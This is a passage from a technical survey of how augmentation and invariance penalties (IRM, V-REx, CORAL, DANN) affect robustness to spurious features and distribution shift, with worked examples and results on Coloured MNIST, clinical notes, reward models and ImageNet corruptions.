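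Akbar and his co-authors prove that, for a linear model with normally distributed variables and unlimited data, such an augmentation never increases confounding bias. It reduces the bias exactly when it changes X along spurious features, the ones that carry the hidden cause's influence.

Suppose, for example, that Y = x₁ + C and x₂ = C, where x₁ and C are independent with variance 1, and we regress Y on x₁ and x₂. Changing x₂ would not affect Y, but the regression gives x₂ a weight of 1 because it equals C. Adding noise with variance v to x₂ lowers its weight to 1/(1 + v), which is 0.5 for v = 1 and 0.1 for v = 9. Adding noise to a third, unrelated feature would leave the weight on x₂ at 1.

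Developers normally discard G after altering an example, but Akbar and his co-authors use it in training. The outcome does not depend on a randomly chosen angle, so the model's average prediction should not depend on it either. They minimise this loss for a model h:

E[(Y − E[h(GX) | G])²] + α · E[(Y − h(GX))²]

The first term compares Y with the model's average prediction for each value of G, so the loss rises if that average varies with G. The second term is the ordinary loss on altered data. A smaller α gives more weight to the first term.

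In the linear model, this has the same effect as training against the worst alteration with variance up to 1/α + 1 times the original's. In the two-feature case with v = 1, setting α to 0.1 is equivalent to adding noise with a variance of 11, which lowers the weight on x₂ from 0.5 to about 0.08.

In simulations, augmentation brought the estimate closer to f, and the additional term brought it closer still. Extra data cannot explain these gains, because the augmented datasets were no larger than the originals. Intermediate values of α worked best, because very small ones suit only unlimited data.

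They also used recordings from an optical device, in which a webcam filmed tiny images on a screen while a sensor measured the light. A hidden variable controlled two lamps, one affecting the webcam and the other the sensor. Adding random noise to the images again worked better than ordinary regression, and using the additional term worked better than all the other methods tested. On Coloured MNIST, small random changes to colour and position gave substantial gains over ERM, and one version of the full method performed best.

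Because the theorem rules out harm, Akbar and his co-authors recommend generous use of any alteration that leaves the outcome unchanged, such as rotating pictures of cats and dogs. The PACS results are a reason for caution, because random rotation made a network much worse at recognising animals and other objects, even though it left their labels unchanged. The theorem covers linear models with unlimited data, whereas the network was nonlinear and trained on a few thousand photographs.

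### Rewriting clinical notes and reviews

A program can easily change the hue of an image, but changing the style of a document without changing its meaning is harder. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) tried to do this with clinical notes. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to particular caregivers, so a caregiver's writing style can predict the diagnosis, but this link will probably not hold at another hospital.

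Their aim is to obtain every note as each caregiver would have written it. With N notes and K caregivers, the training loss is:

(1/NK) · Σᵢ Σ_c ℓ(h(xᵢ(c)), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ(c) is note i in the style of caregiver c, yᵢ is the diagnosis and ℓ is the loss. Each diagnosis appears equally often in every style, so keeping the original notes in the training set does not preserve the correlation between style and diagnosis. The same is true of the photographs when each has a copy with the opposite background.

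A simple rewrite can introduce errors. If one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it, a language model may treat blood pressure readings as part of that caregiver's style and invent them for other patients. Feder and his co-authors therefore use medication and laboratory records to find similar patients. In the main experiments, they augment a patient's data using numerical representations of the notes. They find a similar patient whose discharge summary was written by caregiver c, calculate how that summary differs from the similar patient's earlier note, and add the difference to the original patient's earlier note. This assumes that the change of caregiver would have had the same effect on both patients' notes.

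The researchers compare rewriting with reweighting, a simpler remedy that gives more weight to notes with unusual combinations of caregiver and diagnosis. They derive an upper bound on the error of each method. The bound for reweighting grows as the correlation between caregiver and diagnosis gets stronger, because the unusual combinations become scarce. The bound for rewriting does not grow with the correlation, but it includes the average distance between the rewritten notes and genuine ones. Rewriting should therefore be most useful when the correlation is strong and the rewrites are accurate. In simulations, reweighting did better only when the rewrites were very inaccurate.

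On notes from other hospitals, the method raised precision in identifying medical conditions by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8. It also did better than reweighting and three methods that change the training objective. Unguided rewriting by a language model gave the best results at the original hospital but helped less at other hospitals than any of these methods.

The researchers also trained models to predict ratings from restaurant reviews, using data in which mentions of food were correlated with the rating. When the test data lacked that correlation, accuracy was 64% with ordinary training, 62% with unguided rewriting, 68% with reweighting and 75% with rewrites based on matched reviews. As on PACS, adding variety without a causal model lowered accuracy.

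### Edits that cover too few features

Feder and his co-authors change the spurious feature and keep the label. In another approach, people make the smallest edit to a text that changes its label. Everything they leave unchanged then appears with both labels, so a model should learn to ignore it, and nobody has to name the spurious feature.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) shows why this can fail. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Suppose the first sentence says that two children are eating pizza. An editor can turn "the two children are eating" into a contradiction by replacing "eating" with "drinking". The word "two" then appears under both the "follows" and "contradicts" labels, so the model learns to ignore numbers and will later miss the contradiction in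 "the three children are eating".

They prove a version of this for a linear model. If edits change every useful feature, training on them gives the ideal model, which ignores spurious features. If edits change only some useful features, the rest look spurious too. Under the theorem's assumptions, training on edited data is worse than training on the original data when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the useful signal, measured by the squared length of the features' mean.

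In their experiments on this task, each training set had 1,400 examples. A model trained on one kind of edit did well on that kind and often worse than ordinary training on others:

| Training data | Accuracy on replaced words | Accuracy on inserted words | Accuracy on negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

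The pattern did not hold on a dataset of yes/no questions, which had larger training sets. There, training with replaced words also improved accuracy on all the other kinds of edit.

Joshi and He also trained two language models on a mixture of edits and tested them on sentences from other sources. RoBERTa, the stronger of the two, scored 70.0% with edited examples and 73.8% with the same number of ordinary ones. BERT scored 60.2% and 59.7%, respectively. The edits strengthened an existing shortcut, because editors often created contradictions by adding words such as "not". Accuracy on sentences that contained such a word without being contradictory fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

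An earlier study, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), reached a similar conclusion. It found that edited examples improved generalisation, but no more than a similar number of ordinary new examples did.

When Joshi and He used more kinds of edit but the same number of examples, accuracy on sentences from other sources rose. The objection therefore applies to narrow sets of edits, and it is weaker when a developer edits a known spurious feature and leaves the useful ones unchanged.

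### Rewritten answers for reward models

Recent research applies this more targeted approach to reward models, which score a language model's answers to guide its training. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. If preferred answers tend to be longer or contain more lists, the reward model may learn to reward length and lists even when they don't make an answer better.

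In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) study five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They respond to Joshi and He by targeting specific biases instead of collecting general edits. To measure a bias, they had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, then compared which version people preferred with which version reward models scored higher. The reward models' scores favoured a different version from the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

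For training, the researchers took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and rewrote the rejected answer to include it. The reward model then learned to prefer the chosen answer to, for example, a wordier version of the rejected one. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

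The researchers attribute these increases to overcorrection, which their method makes likely. The rewritten answer always loses, so the feature is not randomised. In a sample of the original data, when only one answer had a list, people preferred the answer with the list 65.5% of the time. For every 100 such pairs, adding 31 in which the list loses would bring this rate down to 50%, and adding more would train the model to penalise lists. People also had some real preference for lists, so even 50% may be too low.

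In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) augment the data without naming the spurious features. They ask a language model to list the qualities that make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance, and to rewrite answers to be better or worse in one of them. They also match pairs of existing answers with unrelated questions and label each pair a tie. Neither answer is useful for the new question, but the two still differ in length and style, so the reward model learns to give these differences no weight. The method improved average accuracy on the same general test by up to 5.4%. Joshi and He's objection still applies if the list of qualities omits something important.

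All these methods depend on accurate rewriting, and two papers add checks. *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds a known bias to rejected answers, then uses a second call to a language model to confirm that the bias is present and that the chosen answer is still better. *DynaCF* (2026) shortens preferred answers or removes repetition from them. By default, it discards a rewrite that shares less than 55% of its words or word fragments with the original. It uses the rewrites to estimate how sensitive the reward model is to length and padding, and weights each training example accordingly.

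Researchers have also applied the idea to training the language model itself. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) presents about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ in demographic information, labelled by whether this information should affect a correct answer. Where it should not, the training method equalises the expected rewards for the two prompts. The researchers report more consistent behaviour with no loss of quality. The method combines altered examples with a requirement to treat both versions equally, rather than relying on the examples alone.

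## The case for putting invariance into the training objective

Most of the augmentations above depend on a developer who can name the spurious feature and alter it without damaging anything else. Often this isn't possible. For example, slides from two hospitals may differ in ways that no one has noticed, or that no program can imitate. Supporters of invariance penalties want to use the training data to identify spurious features instead. If the data come from several environments, and the environment of each example is recorded, a spurious feature can be detectable because its link with the label is stronger in some environments than in others. An invariance penalty is a term in the training loss that steers the model away from such features. Arjovsky and his co-authors say that augmentation enforces invariances the developer already knows, while their method, invariant risk minimisation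 (IRM), discovers unknown ones.

Researchers commonly pool data from different environments, which discards information about what varies between them and what stays the same. The creators of MNIST, for example, shuffled digits from different writers so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes, which erased any record of what stays the same from one writer to the next. Suppose that cows stand on grass in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another. The pooled photographs show a strong link between cows and grass, but the photographs have to be kept separate by country to show that the link varies.

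A small regression problem from the same paper makes the point with numbers. X₁ influences Y, and Y influences X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

In one environment σ² is 10 and in the other it is 20. A regression of Y on both variables gives X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. A regression on X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both environments. The regression on both variables predicts better in training, but it fails badly in an environment where something sets X₂ to a million, while the regression on X₁ alone is unaffected.

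### Deriving the IRM penalty

IRM treats a model as two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. The aim is a representation on which one classifier is the best possible in every training environment:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w must minimise Rₑ(w∘Φ) in every environment e

Rₑ is the risk, or average loss, in environment e. A single classifier can be best in every environment if Φ passes on only the animal's shape, but not if Φ passes on the colour of the ground, because the best classifier then relies more on colour where colour is more strongly linked to the label.

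Solving this exactly is hard, because every candidate Φ requires a separate search for the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and his co-authors simplify the problem in three steps:

1. They replace the strict requirement with a penalty on how far w is from being the best classifier in each environment.
2. They measure this by the slope of the risk as w changes, which is zero at the best classifier. The distance between w and the best classifier would be a more obvious measure, but it jumps abruptly at the very representation they want.
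3. They fix w at the number 1, since Φ can absorb any rescaling of w. Φ then produces the prediction itself.

The result is the practical version of IRM:

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

If multiplying all the model's outputs by the same factor would not lower the loss in that environment, the slope is zero. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

### The penalty on Coloured MNIST

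*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces Coloured MNIST to two inputs, shape and colour, each of which is +1 or −1, like the label Y. As in the images, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, and colour agrees with it 90% or 80% of the time, depending on the training environment.

Under the squared loss ½(prediction − Y)², a rule that predicts a times the colour has risk ½(a² − 2am + 1), where m is the average of colour times label. The slope is a(a − m). Since m is 0.8 in the environment with 90% agreement and 0.6 in the one with 80%, the slope is zero at a = 0.8 in the first and at a = 0.6 in the second, and only a = 0 makes it zero in both. For a rule based on shape, m is 0.5 in both environments, so a = 0.5 makes both slopes zero.

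| Rule | Loss at 90% colour agreement | Loss at 80% | Sum of squared slopes | Loss at 10% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × colour | 0.185 | 0.325 | 0.0098 | 1.305 |
| 0.5 × shape | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |

Without the penalty, the colour rule has a lower total training loss than the shape rule (0.51 against 0.75). With the penalty, the shape rule has the lower total once λ exceeds about 24.5. The best ERM rule uses both inputs but follows colour whenever the two conflict, so it is wrong 90% of the time in the test environment.

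On the actual images, IRM scored 70.8% in the training environments, about 17 points below ERM, and 66.9% at test, about 50 points above ERM. It achieved this test result even though nothing in the training data marked colour as the problem.

### Equalising the risk

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), Krueger, Caballero and colleagues propose a simpler penalty, V-REx, on the variance of the risk across the m training environments:

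Σₑ Rₑ + β · Var(R₁, …, Rₘ)

The table above shows why this can work. The colour rule's loss rises by 0.14 when colour agreement falls from 90% to 80%, and it keeps rising at the same rate to 1.305 at 10% agreement. A rule with equal losses in the two training environments has no such trend to continue. To equalise the losses, V-REx may have to make the model worse in the environment where it does best.

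V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy on Coloured MNIST with the settings Arjovsky and his co-authors had used for IRM. But Krueger and colleagues note that some of the scores in this comparison came from tuning on the test environment, which a developer would not have. They also ran the methods on DomainBed, a benchmark suite with a different protocol, and chose settings using only held-out data from the training environments. On Coloured MNIST, ERM then scored 52.0%, IRM 51.8% and V-REx 52.1%. This is a serious problem for the claim that penalties need no outside knowledge. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in the training environments, so a developer who selects settings by accuracy there will choose a weak penalty.

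Equal risk is the wrong goal when the labels in one environment are noisier. If one hospital mislabels more slides than another, a model that classifies the tissue perfectly will have a higher loss there, and V-REx will push it to do worse at the other hospital. IRM avoids this because the best prediction from the tissue can be the same at both hospitals even when the losses differ.

V-REx has an advantage over IRM when the mix of inputs also changes between environments. Krueger and his co-authors tested both on versions of Coloured MNIST whose training environments also differed in their balance of classes, digits or shades, and V-REx did better on all three. But both methods were hard to tune. In a search over 340 random settings, with strong imbalance, IRM never beat chance, while V-REx did so in 4.4% of trials for classes, 23.7% for digits and 2.0% for shades.

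### Matching the features

Two older methods penalise differences in the model's internal features across environments. Researchers developed both for domain adaptation, in which a developer has labelled examples from a source environment and unlabelled ones from the target. Without target data, the developer can apply the same penalties among the training environments.

*Deep CORAL* (2016) matches the covariances of the features, which record how strongly each feature varies and how each pair varies together. If the network has d features in a layer, and C_S and C_T are their covariance matrices in the two environments, the penalty is:

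(1/4d²) · ‖C_S − C_T‖²

The double bars stand for the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. If one scanner produces stronger colours than another, features that respond to colour will vary more on its slides, and the network can lower the penalty by using those features less. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that two sets of features can have the same covariances and still differ in other ways.

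*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), by Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, describes DANN, a method that aims to make the whole distribution of features the same across environments. One classifier predicts the label from the features, and a second predicts the environment. During training, gradients from both classifiers update the network that produces the features, but a gradient reversal layer first flips the sign of the second classifier's gradient. That classifier therefore gets better at recognising the environment while the network learns features that make recognition harder. Ilse and his co-authors similarly selected augmentations by how well they hid the environment.

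CORAL and DANN equalise the distribution of features across environments, whereas IRM equalises the relationship between the features and the label. Matching distributions is the wrong goal when useful features are more common in some environments than in others. For example, tumours might appear in half of one hospital's patches and in 90% of another's. If the features have the same distribution at both, the model must predict "tumour" equally often at both. A model that is always right at the first hospital will then predict "tumour" for only half of the second hospital's patches, and can be right on at most 60% of them. Arjovsky et al. use the same proportions to criticise DANN, but they give the maximum accuracy as 20%, which is too low. Camera traps have the same problem, because different species pass different cameras.

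A variant of DANN matches the features separately within each label. This would work on Coloured MNIST, where the digits are equally common in every environment. It would fail if one environment had more 0s and another more 4s, even though they share a label. IRM tolerates such changes, but its invariance is also wrong in some cases. For example, if two hospitals apply different standards for what counts as a tumour, the same tissue should lead to different predictions.

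### How many environments IRM needs

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski analyse data in which some features have the same relationship with the label in every environment and d others have a relationship that changes between environments. They prove that, with linear models and unlimited data, IRM finds the best invariant predictor only if there are more than d training environments. With d or fewer, some predictor that uses the changing features also satisfies IRM's requirement and has a lower training loss, so IRM ranks it above the best invariant predictor.

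For example, suppose the varying features are ground colour and sky brightness. For cows they average (2, 1) in one environment and (1, 2) in another, with opposite signs for camels and the same amount of noise throughout. Neither feature alone is equally informative in both environments, but their sum averages 3 in both. The same classifier on the sum is therefore best in both environments, so IRM keeps it, but it will give wrong answers in a new environment where the averages are (−2, −1). A third training environment with averages of (1, 1) would show that the sum is unstable. Coloured MNIST has two training environments and only one spurious feature, so it meets the condition. Photographs and microscope slides contain many such features, and Camelyon17 has only three training hospitals.

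For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the varying features on inputs resembling the training data and otherwise behaves like ERM. Its penalty is close to zero because it ignores those features on nearly all the training examples. In an environment far from the training ones, it matches ERM on nearly every example, and it gets almost everything wrong if the varying features' links to the label are reversed there. The same construction defeats V-REx. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that these penalties help only when the training environments cover the range of possible ones, in which case ERM should do as well. Their proof shows that such a predictor exists, but doesn't show that training would produce it.

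The practical penalty also has a weakness that the full IRM requirement lacks. Kamath and colleagues consider training environments in which shape agrees with the label 90% of the time and colour agrees 80% or 75% of the time, depending on the environment. One rule always predicts the sign given by the shape, with a value of ±0.96 when shape and colour agree and ±0.29 when they conflict. It is overconfident when they agree and underconfident when they conflict. The penalty measures only whether multiplying all the outputs by the same factor would improve them, so the two errors cancel and the penalty is zero. When colour agreement drops to 10%, this rule has a loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for full IRM.

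In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, Huh and Baidya (2022) reply with a different constraint. They require the average of the output times the label to be equal across environments, instead of requiring a zero slope in each one. The rule above has averages of about 0.70 and 0.67, so the constraint excludes it but allows any rule based only on shape. They prove that for linear problems the constraint removes every spurious feature, provided the training environments vary enough and outnumber the spurious features. This fixes the flaw in the penalty, but it does not reduce the number of environments a developer must collect.

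### When IRM and ERM learn the same rule

Even with enough environments, a penalty may add nothing. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), Ahuja, Wang and colleagues compare how much data IRM and ERM need. They first show that the two methods approach the same predictor under covariate shift, where the inputs differ between environments but a given input has the same expected label everywhere. With many candidate models, the sample sizes that guarantee a given accuracy are also nearly the same, because the two formulas differ only by a factor of two inside a logarithm.

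Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) learn different predictors when the spurious feature contains information about the label that the useful features lack. This happens if the label influences the spurious feature, or if a hidden cause influences both. ERM then uses the spurious feature even with unlimited data, whereas IRM approaches the right predictor in the linear and polynomial problems studied, if the environments are numerous and varied enough.

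Ahuja and colleagues tested this on four versions of Coloured MNIST, with between 1,000 and 60,000 training images. ERM and IRM performed similarly in the version where the digit fully determined the label and the correlation arose because the researchers mostly kept images whose colour matched the label. In the other three, which included the original, IRM did better, and ERM still performed poorly with more data. However, in the version where a hidden cause alone produced the correlation, IRM still had an error of 45%, barely better than guessing, compared with 70% for ERM.

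Most image classification may be closer to the version where both methods performed similarly. People usually label a photograph by looking at it, so the picture contains enough information to determine the label. Arjovsky et al. suggest this as a reason for ERM's success. But the methods can also perform similarly because both fail. The theory assumes that every environment covers all possible inputs and that data are plentiful, whereas Nagarajan et al. found that ERM relied on a spurious feature even when the digit alone was enough to determine the label.

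### Networks that fit their training data perfectly

IRM and V-REx compute their penalties on the training examples, and large networks often classify all of these correctly. If a network is also confident on every example, its loss is close to zero in every environment, so the variance that V-REx penalises and the slopes that IRM penalises are close to zero too. A network trained on Waterbirds could therefore use the background for most photographs, memorise the 240 exceptions, and receive almost no penalty from either method.

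*Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result for linear classifiers. In its model, each input is the sum of a useful signal, a spurious signal whose strength varies between two training environments, and random noise. The inputs have more dimensions than there are examples. For some signal strengths, a classifier exists that fits all the training data and ignores the spurious signal, but no training method can reliably find it. Any method that separates the training data by a set margin, however small, has at least a 99% probability of producing a classifier that is wrong at least half the time in some environment.

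In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from another, IRM, V-REx and CORAL all did better than ERM when the inputs had few dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the methods began to fit the training data perfectly and lost their advantage. On Waterbirds, Wald and colleagues penalised the difference in missed detections between the two backgrounds. The penalty worked until the classifier had about 1,000 features, at which point it could fit all the training examples.

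As a remedy, Wald and colleagues propose training a separate classifier on part of each environment's data, then using the remaining data to combine the two classifiers under an invariance constraint. The second stage has only two weights to adjust, too few to memorise the examples. On Waterbirds, a version that reused the same data in both stages reduced the difference in missed detections by an average of 20%, regardless of the number of features. The negative result therefore applies to penalties on models that fit their training data, not to invariance in general. The paper's analysis also excludes the kinds of invariance that augmentation can impose, which Wald and colleagues note have worked well with large models.

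### Augmented copies as environments

A developer with data from only one environment could treat the original images as one environment and altered copies as another. For IRM to work, the spurious feature's link to the label must vary in strength between environments, while the useful features' link to the label stays the same. Two random halves of a dataset do not meet this condition, and neither do originals and their mirror images. In both cases the spurious link is equally strong in the two environments, so the IRM penalty does not discourage the model from relying on it.

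Random recolouring creates a difference between the originals and the copies that an invariance penalty can use. If colour agrees with the label in 90% of the originals, it will agree in 50% of the copies, so the best weight for a rule based on colour is 0.8 in the originals and zero in the copies. In the two-input version of Coloured MNIST, 0.5 × shape is then the only useful linear rule with no penalty. If a developer keeps the originals in the training set, a model trained with ERM still relies on colour, and adding the penalty could remove that reliance.

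Copies could also help supply the number of environments that Rosenfeld and his co-authors require. If a developer can break the link of each of the d spurious features separately, the originals plus one set of copies per feature make d + 1 environments. But the developer must then name and alter every one of those features, which penalties were supposed to make unnecessary. An unaltered spurious feature keeps the same link in every set of copies, so the penalty does not discourage the model from using it.

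The alterations must also leave the useful features intact. If recolouring makes some digits hard to read, shape will predict the label less accurately in the copies than in the originals. IRM will then penalise reliance on shape as well as colour, and V-REx will push the model to do worse on the originals to match its performance on the damaged copies.

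## The case that augmentation only widens the training distribution

A network that trains on altered images may learn to handle those alterations and nothing more general. In that case, augmentation only widens the training distribution, and the model improves only where test conditions resemble the generated images. Sceptics accept that augmentation raises scores. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a paper on recognising corrupted images, describes augmentation as a dominant approach that consistently improves robustness. But if a test contains blurred images and the augmentations produce something like blur, a higher score may only reflect training on similar images. Testing the model on a kind of variation absent from its training images would show whether it learned anything more general.

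### Training on one kind of noise and testing on another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained copies of ResNet-50 from scratch to sort ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories, where random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. One copy trained on ordinary colour photographs, and eight others each trained on one kind of altered image, such as greyscale, rotated, blurred or noisy images.

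These specialised networks beat human observers by a large margin on the distortions they had trained on, but training on one distortion did not generally help with others. The clearest failure was between uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. The two look similar to people, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other.

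Training on more distortions did not solve the problem. Two more networks each trained on eight of the nine kinds of image, with one of the two noises left out. They reached high accuracy on all eight, but only 11% to 14% on the noise they had not seen. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

Some networks trained on two distortions did improve on a few others, but they had trained for twice as long, and Geirhos and colleagues think this may explain most of the improvement. The experiment also covered only eight kinds of image, which is little variety compared with AugMix's random chains of operations, so it leaves open whether training on much wider variation would help with unseen distortions.

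### Measuring how close the augmentations come to the test

Researchers usually remove any augmentation that also appears in the test, as in AugMix. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) show that this may not be enough. They trained networks on small images without motion blur and tested them on motion-blurred ones. Geometric alterations helped a lot, but colour alterations did not help. The training procedure overlaid several altered copies of each image, and shifted copies look like blur when overlaid.

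To measure such similarities, they describe an alteration t by its average effect on a network's internal features g:

f(t) = average over images x of [ g(t(x)) − g(x) ]

The distance between a set of augmentations A and a type of corruption C is then the distance from the corruption's average effect to the nearest augmentation:

distance(A, C) = min over a in A of ‖ f(a) − average of f(c) over c in C ‖

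They use the nearest augmentation because a network needs only a few relevant examples. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until that noise was almost absent from the mixture.

Mintun and colleagues then took nine simple operations and trained a network with each of the 512 possible subsets. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between error and the distance from augmentations to corruption was above 0.6, so networks usually did better on corruptions close to their augmentations. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because the features represent it poorly.

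They also built a second version of ImageNet-C. They chose the ten of 30 new corruptions that were least similar to the original 15, and set their severity so that a network with standard training had about the same error rate on both versions. They tested several augmentation methods on both, including AutoAugment, a policy found by automatic search; Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches; and DeepAugment, which passes images through image-to-image networks whose internal calculations have been randomly altered.

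| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylised images | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

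Every method gained less on the dissimilar corruptions. Patch Gaussian kept an eighth of its advantage, while AugMix kept 60%. Five models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop, which suggests the dissimilar corruptions are not simply harder.

These results support a weaker version of the sceptical view. Gains shrink as the test moves away from the usual corruptions, but the broader methods still help. Some of the remaining gain may also come from similarity between the augmentations and the new corruptions, because the researchers chose the corruptions for their distance from ImageNet-C, not from each augmentation. Without two of the ten new corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% for standard training. AugMix still does better, at 54.3%.

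### Effective robustness and natural shifts

All these tests use synthetic changes, which a program applies to existing images. A natural shift comes from unmodified photographs collected in a different way. For example, ImageNetV2 is a new test set built by repeating the procedure behind ImageNet, and models score lower on it than on the original.

Comparing models on a natural shift is difficult because a model that is better in general will usually be better on the new photographs too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate these two effects. They plot each model's accuracy on the ordinary test set, acc₁, against its accuracy on the shifted one, acc₂. They then fit a line through the models that had no special training for robustness, after transforming both accuracies to ln(acc/(1 − acc)). This line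 gives β, the accuracy to expect on the shifted test from a model's ordinary accuracy. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it exceeds this:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Suppose the line predicts 65% on the shifted test for models that score 76% on the ordinary one. A model that scores 76% on the ordinary test and 67% on the shifted one has an effective robustness of 2 percentage points. If a method raises both scores but the model stays on the line, the model's effective robustness is zero.

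A method can also raise effective robustness while lowering both accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in acc₂ that the method produces in a given model. Useful methods improve both measures.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Many of the models trained with augmentation or other robustness methods were more accurate on synthetic corruptions than their standard ImageNet accuracy predicted, but this advantage, called effective robustness, rarely carried over to natural shifts. The correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. Training on much more data helped in some cases, by up to 2.1 percentage points, but one network trained on 300 million images scored 0.23 points below its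 predicted accuracy.

This is what the sceptical view predicts, since photographs in ImageNetV2 do not look like noisy or blurred copies of ImageNet photographs. But it doesn't establish that augmentation taught the models nothing general. A model could, for instance, have stopped relying on fine texture and still gained nothing on ImageNetV2, because the two datasets don't differ in texture.

### Separating shape preference from stylisation

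Training on stylised images increased both shape preference and robustness to corruptions. If the shape preference causes the robustness, this is a counterexample to the claim that augmentation only widens the training distribution, because it has also changed which features the network uses. But stylisation also shows each object in many different appearances, and this variety might be the cause instead.

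Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, set out to separate these explanations. They used 20 ImageNet classes and made several alternatives to stylised photographs:

- Edge maps keep an object's outlines but remove its texture and colour. They encourage the use of shape without adding varied styles.
- Stylised edge maps have the same outlines with the style of a painting added.
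- Superpositions are an equal blend of a stylised edge map and the original photograph, which restores much of the natural texture.

Each network trained first on one kind of altered image, then on a mixture of altered and ordinary photographs. Another network trained first on edge maps and later on stylised photographs. All classified about 87% of ordinary photographs correctly, so differences in general accuracy cannot explain the results. The researchers measured shape preference by counting how often each network chose the shape or the texture in 100 pictures where the two conflict.

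| Training images | Shape choices | Texture choices | Accuracy on ImageNet-C corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Superpositions | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

These results don't suggest that shape preference produces robustness. The edge-map network chose shape more often than the network trained on stylised photographs, but it was less accurate on corrupted images and did slightly worse than the network with ordinary training. The superposition network was the most robust, although it chose shape only 22 times. Adding painting styles to edge maps raised accuracy by almost ten points.

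Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylisation helps because it is strong augmentation, and that shape preference is mostly a by-product. They suggest that the best training images vary widely in appearance but stay close to natural photographs. Styles taken from other photographs in the dataset worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings. The separation between shape preference and robustness also appeared with 200 classes and with other network designs.

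In another test, they took the network trained on ordinary photographs and used corrupted images to adjust only the scaling and shifting of its internal features. Accuracy on blurred images rose from 43.0% to 77.3%, even though the filters were unchanged. The network therefore already had features that worked on blurred images but gave them too little weight. Training on a corruption can improve accuracy without teaching the network new features.

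The experiment shows that a stronger preference for shape is not enough for robustness, but it is weaker evidence that shape is irrelevant. Edge maps look so unlike photographs that the researchers gave them only a hundredth of the usual weight in the second stage, to protect accuracy on ordinary images. A network may learn to use outlines in edge maps and in pictures with conflicting textures, yet fail to find outlines in a noisy photograph.

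The finding removes one argument against the sceptical view but does not prove that view. Paintings do not look much like camera noise, so similarity to the test images does not obviously explain why stylised training helps. Mintun and colleagues suggest that stylised training mainly helps with corruptions that affect fine detail, which are less common in their second set. This could explain why the gain from stylised training fell from 5.7 points to 1.9.

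### Improvements on natural images

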